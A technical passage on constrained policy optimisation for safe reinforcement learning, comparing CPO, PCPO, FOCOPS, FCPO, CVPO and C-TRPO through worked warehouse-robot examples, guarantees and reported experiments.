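The proof would hold even for an update that always returned the current policy, and a valid penalty can make the exact update do this. For example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it drives fast and 0 otherwise. Its reward return is then 10p/(1 + 0.09p), which is 1.96 at p = 0.2 and 3.33 at the best feasible policy, p = 0.344.

Suppose the designer fixes ε in the reward penalty at a value that is valid for every candidate. The extreme candidate, "always fast", has an average reward advantage of 0.786. Raising p by x then gives a surrogate gain of 9.65x and a penalty of 139x, so the penalty exceeds the gain however small the step. The candidate with the highest certified reward is therefore the current policy, p = 0.2. Every update returns this policy, and the robot stays at 59 per cent of the achievable reward.

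The KL form stalls in the same way, because the square root of the KL divergence is roughly linear in x for small steps.

A fixed coefficient in the cost condition causes a different problem. From p = 0.2, it would limit the first step to p = 0.209 even without the reward penalty. Later steps would be smaller, since each uses up some of the cost budget. Once the robot reached the limit at p = 0.344, the condition would reject every change, including one that makes the robot safer. Lowering p by 0.01 reduces the surrogate cost by 0.008 but adds a penalty of 0.100, so the certified cost is 0.392. In this small task the robot would have no reason to change its policy, because p = 0.344 is the best feasible one. In a warehouse with a second hazard zone where speed earned more, the best policy might be to drive more slowly in the first zone and faster in the second, but with so large a coefficient,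 no small step in that direction would pass the check.

The cure is a penalty that shrinks faster than the step. The bound of Achiam and colleagues already has this property if ε is computed afresh for each candidate. A policy close to the current one has an average advantage close to zero in every state, so ε shrinks along with the total variation, and their product is quadratic. The certified gain in reward becomes

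9.65x − 174x²

which is positive for small x and largest at x = 1/36, or about 0.028. The first update then moves p from 0.2 to 0.228. The true reward return rises by 0.27, of which the formula certifies 0.13. Further updates bring p to 0.256, 0.283 and 0.311. At that point the cost condition starts to shorten the steps, and p continues to 0.334, 0.342 and, on the seventh update, 0.344. Every policy on the way is feasible.

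The bound of Schulman and colleagues also uses the same coefficient for all candidates, but it avoids the stall because it squares the total variation. In this example it gives a smaller first step, to p = 0.217. A third way to avoid the stall is to restrict the candidates and choose a coefficient that is valid for the restricted set. If p may change by at most 1/36 per update, a much smaller fixed coefficient suffices, the penalty is half the gain, and the update takes the full step.

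*Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) gives a general condition that explains these cases. It considers updates that maximise the advantage minus a penalty, where the penalty is never negative and both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. The KL divergence meets this condition, but its square root and the total variation distance do not, because they have a kink at the current policy. With such a penalty, an exact update never lowers the return, and the returns converge to the best achievable value. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) uses this result as the basis for a search for new algorithms. The theorem does not include a cost limit, so although it rules out one cause of stalling in the constrained update, it does not show that the run ends at the best feasible policy.

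Even without a stall, progress can be very slow. The penalty coefficient contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. In the example, raising γ to 0.99 cuts the step in p from 1/36 to 1/396, so the same change in p takes 44 updates instead of four, even though the physical task is the same. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that the performance difference identity degenerates as γ approaches 1. He develops a bound for long-run average costs that depends instead on mixing, which is roughly how quickly the system's state stops depending on where it started. The robot's task is easy by that standard, because the robot still leaves the hazard zone after one step.

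Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty coefficient recommended by their theory would make the steps very small, and Achiam and colleagues expected the same of their exact update for discount factors near 1. Setting a smaller coefficient by hand gives up the guarantee. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), it is also hard to find one value that works well even within a single problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. CPO, the practical algorithm, therefore drops the penalties and limits the step with a trust region.

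## What does the practical algorithm, CPO, still guarantee?

If the update has a solution and the solver finds it using exact data, CPO guarantees that the new policy's cost return exceeds the limit by no more than a certain allowance. This is weaker than the guarantee of the certified update, which kept every policy within the limit. The allowance can also be larger than any possible cost return, in which case the guarantee rules out nothing. The case for CPO therefore rests mostly on experiments.

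### From a penalty to a trust region

Written out, CPO's update is

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π with the highest surrogate reward,

subject to J_C(πₖ) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d and E[D_KL(π ‖ πₖ)[s]] ≤ δ

Both averages take their states from πₖ, and the first takes its actions from π.

Dropping the certified update's penalties allows longer steps. In the two-state warehouse task, where the robot drives fast with probability p, the certified update first moves p from 0.2 to 0.228, while a trust region with δ = 0.01 reaches p = 0.259. The gap widens as the discount factor rises. At γ = 0.99, the certified step shrinks to about 0.0025, but the trust region still allows a step of about 0.059.

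The price follows from the KL form of the cost bound behind the certified update. Write ε_C for the ε in that bound, the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. Since CPO caps the surrogate cost at d and the average divergence at δ, Achiam and colleagues obtain

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the allowance above d is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 10,000, or about 140. If every time step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can have a cost return above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the allowance about 5,600 times ε_C. They set a cost limit of 10 for a simulated four-legged robot, and ε_C would have to be under 0.0018 to keep the allowance below that limit.

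These figures treat ε_C as fixed, although it shrinks with the step. In the two-state task, where γ is 0.9, the step to p = 0.259 has an ε_C of 0.0052 and an allowance of 0.066. Cutting δ to a quarter moves the edge of the trust region to p = 0.229, where ε_C is 0.0026 and the allowance is 0.016. The allowance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to δ, not to its square root. It is still much larger than the surrogate's actual error, which is less than 0.001 at p = 0.259.

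A larger task is less reassuring, because a big policy change in a single rarely visited state can make ε_C large while adding little to the average KL divergence that the trust region limits.

The allowance does not build up over training, because the bound starts from d at each update, whatever the cost return of πₖ was. The five-hundredth policy therefore has the same form of guarantee as the first, provided both came from solvable updates.

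Recursive feasibility fails at that condition. A feasible πₖ meets both conditions, so its update has a solution, but the resulting πₖ₊₁ may be infeasible. The next update then lacks the fallback that the certified proof relied on and may have no solution.

Achiam and colleagues give a similar bound on how far the reward return can fall in one update. Their proof uses the current policy as a candidate solution to the update problem, so for CPO it covers only updates that start from a feasible policy. An update that has to bring the cost down may lower the reward to do so.

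### How CPO computes a step

Even without the penalty, the update is too expensive to solve directly for a neural network. CPO therefore simplifies it around the current parameters. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate reward and b the gradient of the surrogate cost. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its first non-zero term is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. The simplified problem is

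maximise gᵀx, subject to J_C(πₖ) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

In two dimensions, the trust region is an ellipse and the cost condition allows everything on one side of a straight line. If the line cuts the ellipse, the best step usually lies where the two boundaries meet.

To find it, CPO solves the dual problem, whose unknowns are a price λ on distance and a price ν on cost. The step is then

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

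With one cost constraint, there are only two Lagrange multipliers to find, however many parameters the network has, and Achiam and colleagues give a formula for them. CPO computes ν, the multiplier for the cost constraint, from scratch at every update, whereas a primal-dual method increases it only in response to violations.

For a network with 5,000 parameters, H has 25 million entries, so inverting it would be impractical. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without forming the inverse.

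For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, g = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and δ = 0.01. The trust region is then a circle of radius √0.02, or about 0.141. Raising the first parameter increases reward and cost equally, while raising the second increases only cost. Without a cost limit, the best step would be (0.141, 0), which adds 0.141 to the cost.

If the cost budget is only 0.05, the step must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 0.05 and x₁² + x₂² = 0.02. The solution with the higher reward is (0.122, −0.072). The Lagrange multipliers are λ = 5.16 and ν = 0.371, so one unit of cost cancels 0.371 units of reward. CPO still raises the first parameter but lowers the second to offset part of the added cost.

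The table gives the step for other budgets. A negative budget means that the current policy is over the limit.

| Cost budget | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.141, 0) | +0.141 | +0.141 |
| 0.05 | (0.122, −0.072) | +0.122 | +0.050 |
| 0 | (0.100, −0.100) | +0.100 | 0 |
| −0.05 | (0.072, −0.122) | +0.072 | −0.050 |
| −0.15 | (−0.009, −0.141) | −0.009 | −0.150 |
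| −0.20 | (−0.100, −0.100) | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| −0.25 | no solution | – | – |

A policy slightly over the limit can return to it and increase its reward in the same update. As the excess grows, returning to the limit requires giving up more reward, until no step within the trust region is large enough to reach it.

CPO computes its step using a linear approximation of the surrogate cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, so the step may violate the original constraints on these quantities. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until sample estimates of both quantities satisfy their constraints.

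The line search works well when there is budget left, because a short enough step always passes. It is less useful for an infeasible policy, because a shorter step also lowers the cost less. If the cost exceeds its limit by 0.05, half of the step (0.072, −0.122) lowers it by only 0.025. The search also cannot detect errors in the surrogate, so a step that sends the robot down the little-used aisle beside the hazard zone can still pass every check.

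### The solvability threshold and the recovery step

How far over the limit can a policy be before the simplified update has no solution? The answer is the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

bᵀx = (H^(−1/2) b)ᵀ(H^(1/2) x) ≥ −√(bᵀH⁻¹b) × √(xᵀHx)

Inside the trust region xᵀHx is at most 2δ, so no step can lower the cost by more than √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). The update therefore has a solution exactly when

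J_C(πₖ) − d ≤ √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b)

In the example, bᵀH⁻¹b is 2 and the threshold is √(0.02 × 2) = 0.2. Achiam and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the trust region in their appendix, so anyone who copies their test without doubling δ gets a threshold of 0.141 and mistakes some solvable updates for unsolvable ones.

The same calculation gives the recovery step, which CPO uses above the threshold. The inequality becomes an equality for

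x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b

This step reduces the cost the most, and it does not depend on g. In the example it is (−0.1, −0.1), the same as the ordinary step when the excess is exactly 0.2. The switch between the two steps is smooth because the set of allowed steps shrinks to this single point as the excess approaches the threshold.

One recovery step may not be enough. If the policy is 1.0 over the limit and the gradients stay the same, four recovery steps bring the excess down to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, after which an ordinary update can remove the rest. Five infeasible policies have run by then, with a total cost regret of 3.0. In practice the gradients change between steps, and the inequality also allows a recovery step to raise the true cost even though the surrogate falls.

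The line search also needs a different test for recovery steps. A recovery step from an excess of 0.25 leaves an estimated excess of 0.05, so it cannot pass the usual cost condition. An implementation has to use a weaker condition, such as requiring only that the estimated cost falls.

A smaller trust region makes it easier to recover from one bad step, even though it allows less recovery per update. The surrogate is correct to first order, so its error grows with the square of the step length, and so in proportion to δ. The threshold grows with √δ, so reducing δ shrinks the error faster than the threshold. Suppose a full step at δ = 0.01 overshoots the limit by 0.3, above the threshold of 0.2. At δ = 0.0025 the step is half as long, the overshoot is about 0.075, and the threshold is 0.1. The next ordinary update then has a solution, provided that the cost gradient is about as large as before.

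With several costs, a step that satisfies every condition may not exist, even if each cost passes its threshold. For example, if two costs are both 0.05 over their limits and every change that lowers one raises the other, no step satisfies both conditions. A feasible policy does not have this problem, since making no change satisfies every condition. The recovery formula also handles only one cost, which was all Achiam and colleagues needed for their experiments.

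### A safety margin through cost shaping

To allow for approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues tighten the limit indirectly. They replace the cost C by

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0

and require the return of C⁺ to stay within d. The return of C is never larger, so any policy that meets the shaped condition also meets the original one, with some room to spare.

In the CPO experiments, Δ is a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few time steps. The network trains further at every update. With Δ added, the warehouse robot would incur a cost for approaching the hazard zone as well as for entering it. This also helps learning, because a cost that appears only inside the zone gives few examples to learn from.

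The margin has no guaranteed size. If the network fails to predict danger in part of the warehouse, Δ is near zero there and the robot has almost no margin. Δ also changes whenever the network does, so a policy can cross the shaped limit without any change in its behaviour. Even the exact proof would have to account for this, because it assumes that the current policy's cost stays fixed between updates.

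Achiam and colleagues also had to estimate the cost gradient carefully. They estimated advantages with a standard method that blends recorded costs with a learned prediction of future costs. A setting λ between 0 and 1 (not the dual price) controls how much the estimate relies on distant recorded costs. For the more complex robots, λ = 1 led to large overestimates of the gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The researchers tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

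Suppose the two-parameter policy is 0.1 over the limit and CPO overestimates b as (2, 2) when it is actually (1, 1). CPO then calculates that reducing x₁ + x₂ by 0.05 is enough to meet the limit. That reduction lowers the true cost by only 0.05, so half of the excess remains.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The point mass had 9 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions, the ant had 32 and 8, and the humanoid had 102 and 10. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units.

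In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a large circle but incurred a cost of 1 for every time step outside a narrow strip. The circle's radius was 15 for the point mass and 10 for the others, while the strip extended only 2.5 or 3 to either side of the centre, so the robot had to give up most of the circle. In the Gather task, it earned a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The humanoid did only the Circle task, so there were five experiments in all. Each point-mass experiment used 5 training seeds, and each of the others used 10.

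In Circle, the limits were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. In Gather, they were 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps of data, which is a lot for one small change to a policy.

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method used the same trust region steps but learned its multiplier gradually. It usually exceeded the limit during training but ended within it. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its reward.

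A fixed penalty was even harder to set. In Ant-Circle, robots trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred very high constraint costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn reward. CPO avoided this tuning by recomputing the weight at each update.

Four of the five cost curves show the shaped cost C⁺, because CPO was limiting that cost. To measure the true cost, Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with and without shaping on both tasks. Shaping removed almost all of the true-cost violation that approximation errors had caused. Without shaping, CPO still nearly met the limits.

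These results support the phrase "near-constraint satisfaction", but they do not show that every policy was feasible. The curves are averages over seeds, so individual policies could have exceeded the limit even where the average was on it. The results also show that the worst-case bound is a poor predictor of typical behaviour. In these tasks it would have allowed violations in the hundreds for an ε_C of 0.1, but the actual violations were small.

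In later tests, reported in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO failed to meet the cost limit in tasks where a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, kept costs lower. The paper suggests approximation error in the policy update as the likely cause of CPO's failure but does not test this separately.

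### Other ways back to the feasible set

Several later algorithms are designed to handle infeasible policies better or to reduce the computation per update. Most keep an ordinary KL trust region, unlike C-TRPO, which changes the region's shape.

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), from 2020, first takes the best reward step in the trust region and then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the cost condition. In the two-parameter example with a budget of 0.05, the reward step gives (0.141, 0) and the projection moves it to (0.096, −0.046). The cost condition holds, but the gain in reward is 0.096, compared with 0.122 for CPO. This fits the description of projection methods as often too conservative in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

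Projection has the advantage of needing no separate recovery rule. At an excess of 0.25, where CPO's update has no solution, projection gives the step (−0.054, −0.196). This step meets the simplified cost condition, but its length is 0.203, well outside the trust region's radius of 0.141, where the surrogate is less reliable.

First order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), also from 2020, is mainly designed to reduce computation. It finds an approximate solution using gradients alone, which avoids working with H. Sun and colleagues report that CPO takes 22 to 32 per cent longer to run because of its calculations with H. But FOCOPS adjusts its multiplier by gradient steps, much as a primal-dual method does, and Sun and colleagues say FOCOPS has no recovery method as effective as CPO's.

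Their own algorithm, feasible constraint policy optimisation (FCPO), moves the cost condition into the objective as an exact penalty:

maximise surrogate reward − σ × max(0, surrogate cost − d), within the trust region

This problem always has a solution, because even an infeasible current policy is a valid candidate with a finite penalty. The penalty is "exact" in the sense that both problems have the same solution once the weight σ is at least as large as the constrained problem's multiplier. In the example with a budget of 0.05, any σ above 0.371 reproduces CPO's step. With σ = 0.2, the best step is (0.137, −0.034), which exceeds the budget by 0.053.

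For an infeasible policy, σ sets how much reward the update gives up to return to feasibility faster. At an excess of 0.25, σ = 1 gives the step (0, −0.141), which lowers the cost by 0.141 and leaves the reward unchanged. With σ = 10, the step is (−0.095, −0.105), almost the same as CPO's recovery step. The same formula therefore covers both ordinary updates and recovery.

Sun and colleagues prove a strong theorem, but for a different version of the update, which also keeps the certified penalties on distance. If σ is large enough, a feasible policy stays feasible and its reward never falls, while an infeasible policy's violation never grows. This would provide recursive feasibility and a useful guarantee for infeasible starting policies. The theorem does not guarantee that the violation reaches zero, and it gives no way to compute a sufficient σ in advance.

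Like the certified update, that version takes very small steps, so Sun and colleagues also replace its distance penalties with a trust region. The new policy's true cost is then at most its surrogate cost plus the same allowance as in CPO. The update still always has a solution, but it may turn a feasible policy into an infeasible one.

The implemented algorithm adds further approximations. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to break the problem into simpler updates of the policy, a slack variable and a multiplier. The policy update uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, and stops early if the KL divergence becomes too large. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for the implemented algorithm is experimental.

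Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO) takes another approach and makes sure that a known feasible policy remains within reach. Each update has two parts. The first computes a target distribution q over actions, without restricting it to what a neural network can represent:

q(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) × exp( (Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η )

Here Q_r and Q_c are the expected total reward and cost after taking action a in state s, λ is the weight on cost, and η controls how far q moves from πₖ. The target q must meet the cost limit and stay within a KL radius δ_q. The second part trains the network to imitate the target while staying within a smaller radius δ_π of the old network.

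The imitation step has no cost condition, so the network can end up infeasible. Its worst-case bound is looser than CPO's, with an allowance of 150 instead of 140 for the numbers above. But if the old policy was feasible and δ_π is smaller than δ_q, the old policy is still inside the next target's trust region. The next target problem therefore has at least one feasible candidate, however poorly the network imitated the last target.

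For two bad steps in a row, the distances are harder to combine because the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a two-step version for Gaussian policies, provided that δ_π is sufficiently small and below δ_q/8. A simpler case makes the factor of eight plausible. If the Gaussians share a fixed spread, the divergence is half a squared distance, so two equal steps in the same direction produce four times the divergence of one. Changes in spread can increase it further. For longer sequences, the paper offers only a conjecture, which would require δ_π to shrink faster than the number of steps grows.

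This guarantees recoverability only for the target, but the robot runs the network. In the target problem, q is also evaluated with the current policy's cost estimates, so a target that looks feasible may have a true cost above the limit. CPO has a rough equivalent of this guarantee, because after one step of size δ the previous policy lies approximately on the edge of the new trust region. CVPO's larger radius puts the previous policy inside the region, with some margin.

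### How FCPO performed

Sun and colleagues compared five algorithms on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Four tasks were to steer a point or a car around a circle or to a goal, and the other four were to make simulated bodies move quickly. The table shows mean reward, then mean cost, for the three trust region methods.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 87.0 / 15.0 | 64.2 / 84.1 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
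| Car, circle | 37.3 / 64.7 | 37.9 / 92.1 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| Point, goal | 20.0 / 26.5 | 16.7 / 29.3 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 22.5 / 30.3 | 19.8 / 30.8 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 / 14.3 | 3,035 / 13.9 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,844 / 21.0 | 2,875 / 0.5 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 / 26.7 | 44.6 / 25.2 | 147.4 / 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 5,934 / 20.4 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

FCPO had the highest reward in every task and a mean cost under the limit in six. CPO was under the limit in four. FOCOPS, Stooke and colleagues' PID method, and P3O, which uses an exact penalty without a trust region, were each under it in three. CPO's failure on the task with the car on the circle is uncertain, because its figures there are identical to P3O's, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

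The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because each figure comes from a single training seed, tested with ten evaluation seeds. The figures therefore show how one trained policy varies between tests, but don't measure how reliably the algorithm produces a good policy. Repeated training runs are especially needed for the swimmer result, where the reward was more than three times that of any rival. The means also hide large differences between tests. For the point on the circle, FCPO's mean cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.2, so some test runs may have exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

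In both goal tasks, FCPO had the highest cost of all five algorithms. Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sparse rewards and randomly placed obstacles. They also varied the penalty weight σ from 5 to 40, and the mean cost in both tasks stayed above 25 at every setting, so a penalty weight that is too small is unlikely to explain the high cost on its own.

The tested policies also differed from the ones the algorithm had constrained. During training, the policies chose actions at random according to their probabilities, but Sun and colleagues switched this randomness off for the evaluation. On the point-circle task, FCPO's reward was about 47 in training and 96 in the test. Its cost fell from between 20 and 24 in the training runs with different values of σ to 13.7 in the test. The update did not guarantee this drop, because its cost condition applied only to the random policy.

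## Can the trust region be shaped to contain only feasible policies?

The trust region can be shaped to contain only feasible policies if the learner knows the true cost return of every candidate policy. Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops CPO's separate cost condition and changes the trust region's distance measure. It adds to the KL divergence a barrier term that grows as a candidate uses up the cost budget and becomes infinite at the limit. Every infeasible policy is then infinitely far from the current one, so a trust region of any finite size contains only feasible policies.

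The practical algorithm has to predict a candidate policy's cost from the current policy's data, as CPO does, and the prediction can be wrong. It can therefore still produce infeasible policies, but its steps tend to keep the cost some way below the limit, which leaves room for error.

### The barrier

Write B = d − J_C(πₖ) for the current policy's cost budget and y = d − J_C(π) for the candidate's. The distance from πₖ to π is

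D(πₖ, π) = E[D_KL(πₖ ‖ π)[s]] + β × [ φ(B) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(B − y) ]

where the average takes its states from πₖ and β > 0 is the weight of the barrier. The function φ is convex, and its slope φ′(y) falls to minus infinity as y approaches zero. (The paper prints this limit as plus infinity, which does not fit its own examples.)

The expression in square brackets is a Bregman divergence. It measures the gap at B between the curve φ and its tangent at y. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero when the two budgets are equal. As the candidate approaches the cost limit, the tangent approaches vertical and the gap grows without bound.

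Milosevic and colleagues suggest two functions for φ:

- φ(y) = −log y gives the barrier B/y − 1 − log(B/y).
- φ(y) = y log y gives the barrier B log(B/y) − B + y.

The warehouse robot has a budget of 0.5. With the logarithm, the barrier is 0.31 for a candidate that keeps half of this budget, 6.7 for one that keeps a tenth and 94 for one that keeps a hundredth. If β = 1 and δ = 0.01, all three are far outside the trust region.

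The ideal update picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those with D(πₖ, π) ≤ δ. It is recursively feasible because the current policy is at distance zero from itself, so the update has a solution, and any policy at a finite distance has some budget left. The argument holds only if B is strictly positive, because the distance is not defined for a policy exactly at the limit.

However, y contains J_C(π), the true cost return of an untried policy. If this value were known, requiring J_C(π) ≤ d would give the same guarantee without a barrier. The certified update did not need this value. The barrier does add caution, because it starts to turn the update away from the limit before the update reaches it.

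Older barrier methods achieve this by adding the barrier to the objective, for example by maximising J(π) + β log(d − J_C(π)). If β = 1 and each unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, this objective peaks when the cost is 0.5 below the limit d, so the final policy stays that far below the limit even if the best feasible policy would reach it. C-TRPO measures its barrier from the current policy, so the barrier recedes as the policy moves, and no fixed gap remains.

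### How much of the budget a step can spend

The practical version replaces the candidate's true cost with the surrogate. Let A be the surrogate's predicted rise in the cost return, so the predicted budget is B − A. The practical barrier is

φ(B − A) − φ(B) + φ′(B) A

which C-TRPO multiplies by β and adds to the usual average KL divergence, with the new policy now first. The order of the two budgets is also reversed, because the line now touches the curve at the current budget B instead of the candidate's.

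With the logarithm, the barrier depends only on the share of the budget that the step leaves, u = (B − A)/B:

u − 1 − log u

Milosevic and colleagues give this form for C-TRPO in their later paper. Suppose the surrogate is exact, δ = 0.01 and β = 1. Even if the KL part were zero, u − 1 − log u could be at most 0.01, which requires u to be at least 0.865. A step can therefore use at most 13.5 per cent of the remaining budget. After ten steps, at least 0.865¹⁰, or 23 per cent, of the initial budget is left, and no finite number of steps can use it all. Raising β to 4 lowers the most a step can use to 6.9 per cent of the remaining budget.

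The robot with a budget of 0.5 could raise its surrogate cost by at most 0.067 in its first step. CPO could raise it by the full 0.5, and in the earlier example it did, but the true cost rose by 0.8 and the policy was infeasible. If the surrogate understates a rise of 0.067 by the same proportion, the true rise is 0.108 and the policy is still well within the limit.

This margin protects only against errors that scale with the predicted rise in cost. If a new policy sends the robot down the aisle it hardly used before, the surrogate predicts almost no extra cost, so the barrier stays close to zero however dangerous the aisle is, and only the KL part limits the step.

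In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used the other function, x log x, because it performed better. With it, the practical barrier is

(B − A) log((B − A)/B) + A

At the limit, where A = B, the first term vanishes and the barrier equals B. The barrier is therefore finite, unlike the ideal barrier for the same function. This happens because the order of the budgets is reversed, and x log x has an infinite slope at zero but a value of 0 there.

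The table shows the largest share of the budget that a single step could use up for δ = 0.01 and β = 1, assuming an exact surrogate and no KL part.

| Remaining budget | Logarithm | x log x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 13.5% | 56% |
| 0.02 | 13.5% | 81% |
| 0.01 or less | 13.5% | everything short of the limit |

With x log x, the robot that starts with a budget of 0.5 could have only 0.0014 left after nine steps, and the barrier would allow it to use nearly all of that in the tenth. The ideal barrier with x log x is stricter near the limit, allowing a policy with a budget of 0.01 to use at most 84 per cent of it in one step.

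The scale of the returns also affects x log x, though not the limit itself. Milosevic and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ in their formulas, and on that scale the robot's budget of 0.5 becomes 0.005 at γ = 0.99. This is below 0.01, so a single step could use up almost all of it. Restoring the original behaviour would take a β of 100. The logarithm avoids this problem because it depends only on proportions.

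An explicit rule still keeps the step inside the limit. Milosevic and colleagues set the practical barrier to infinity whenever the predicted budget B − A is not positive. The trust region therefore excludes any policy whose surrogate cost reaches d, much as CPO's cost condition excludes any policy whose surrogate cost exceeds d. For the logarithm, the rule only covers cases where the formula is undefined, but for x log x at small budgets, it excludes policies that the barrier would not. In both cases the rule applies to the surrogate cost, so the true cost can still exceed the limit.

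### Computing the step

C-TRPO approximates the reward and the trust region in the same way as CPO. With H for the curvature of the KL divergence and b for the gradient of the surrogate cost, its trust region becomes

½ xᵀ( H + βφ″(B) b bᵀ )x ≤ δ

The second derivative φ″(B) is 1/B² for the logarithm and 1/B for x log x. Both grow as the budget shrinks, which narrows the ellipse in the direction that changes the cost but not in the directions that leave the cost unchanged, whereas CPO's ellipse keeps the same shape.

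The table compares the steps that CPO and C-TRPO take before the line search for the earlier two-parameter policy, with H equal to the identity matrix, g = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and δ = 0.01. C-TRPO uses x log x and β = 1.

| Cost budget | CPO: reward, cost | C-TRPO: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.141, +0.141 | +0.131, +0.109 |
| 1 | +0.141, +0.141 | +0.115, +0.058 |
| 0.20 | +0.141, +0.141 | +0.104, +0.017 |
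| 0.05 | +0.122, +0.050 | +0.101, +0.005 |

The cost has no effect on CPO's step until the limit is within reach, and then the step uses the whole budget. C-TRPO gains somewhat less reward per step but uses much less of the budget. As the budget approaches zero, C-TRPO's step tends to (0.1, −0.1), which is parallel to the limit and is the step CPO takes when it has no budget left. Milosevic and colleagues prove that C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero.

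The quadratic approximation omits the rule that excludes infeasible predictions, so the line search has to apply it. Suppose reward and cost rise together, with g = b = (1, 1), and the budget is 0.01. The computed step then raises the surrogate cost by 0.014, which exceeds the budget. Halving the step reduces the rise to 0.007, and the line search accepts the smaller step.

With several costs, the method adds one barrier for each. It needs negligibly more computation than CPO, because both estimate the cost return and its gradient.

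### Recovery with hysteresis

Errors in the estimates can still push a policy over the limit, and some training runs start with a policy that is already over it. The barrier is undefined for such a policy, so C-TRPO switches to a recovery step like CPO's.

Recovery uses hysteresis, meaning that it starts when the cost return exceeds the limit but ends only when the cost return falls below a lower threshold. Suppose the limit is 25 and the recovery threshold is 20, or 80 per cent of the limit, the fraction Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments. A policy with a cost return of 26 triggers recovery. If the next policy costs 23, it is feasible, but recovery continues because 23 is above 20. If the one after that costs 19, ordinary updates resume and the threshold goes back up to 25. The gap between the two thresholds is meant to prevent rapid switching between recovery and ordinary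 updates.

Milosevic and colleagues added the lower threshold because C-TRPO could get stuck at the limit when training began with an infeasible policy. One possible reason, judging from the formula, is that the barrier penalises any change in the budget, including an increase, so near the limit it also slows steps towards safety. With the logarithm and δ = 0.01, a policy with a budget of 0.05 can raise it to only about 0.057 in one ordinary update. Starting ordinary updates from a cost of 20 instead of just under 25 avoids this region, but it means that some updates ignore reward even though the policy is already feasible.

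### What holds for very small steps

Milosevic and colleagues also study the limit of ever smaller steps, in which the policy changes continuously. The parameters then follow a flow, a smooth path that increases the reward using the barrier's measure of distance. They prove that a flow starting from a feasible policy never leaves the feasible set.

A simplified version with a single dimension shows why. Suppose more reward always requires more cost, and the barrier dominates the distance. The budget y then shrinks at a rate κ/φ″(y), where κ is a constant that depends on how much reward a unit of cost buys. The time it takes to fall from B to y is

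(φ′(B) − φ′(y)) / κ

Since φ′(y) goes to minus infinity as y approaches zero, this time becomes infinite and the budget never runs out. For x log x, the time is log(B/y)/κ, so each halving of the budget takes the same amount of time.

The full proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. In these coordinates, the cost return is linear and the feasible set is convex, although the set is generally not convex in a network's parameters. The theorem then follows from known results on flows of this kind. Under the same conditions, the reward also converges to that of the best feasible policy.

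The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and a regular parameterisation, which means that the parameters can represent every policy and that small parameter changes can produce every small change in the policy. A table with a separate number for each action in each state is regular, but a network of ordinary size that controls a walking robot is not, because it cannot represent every possible policy.

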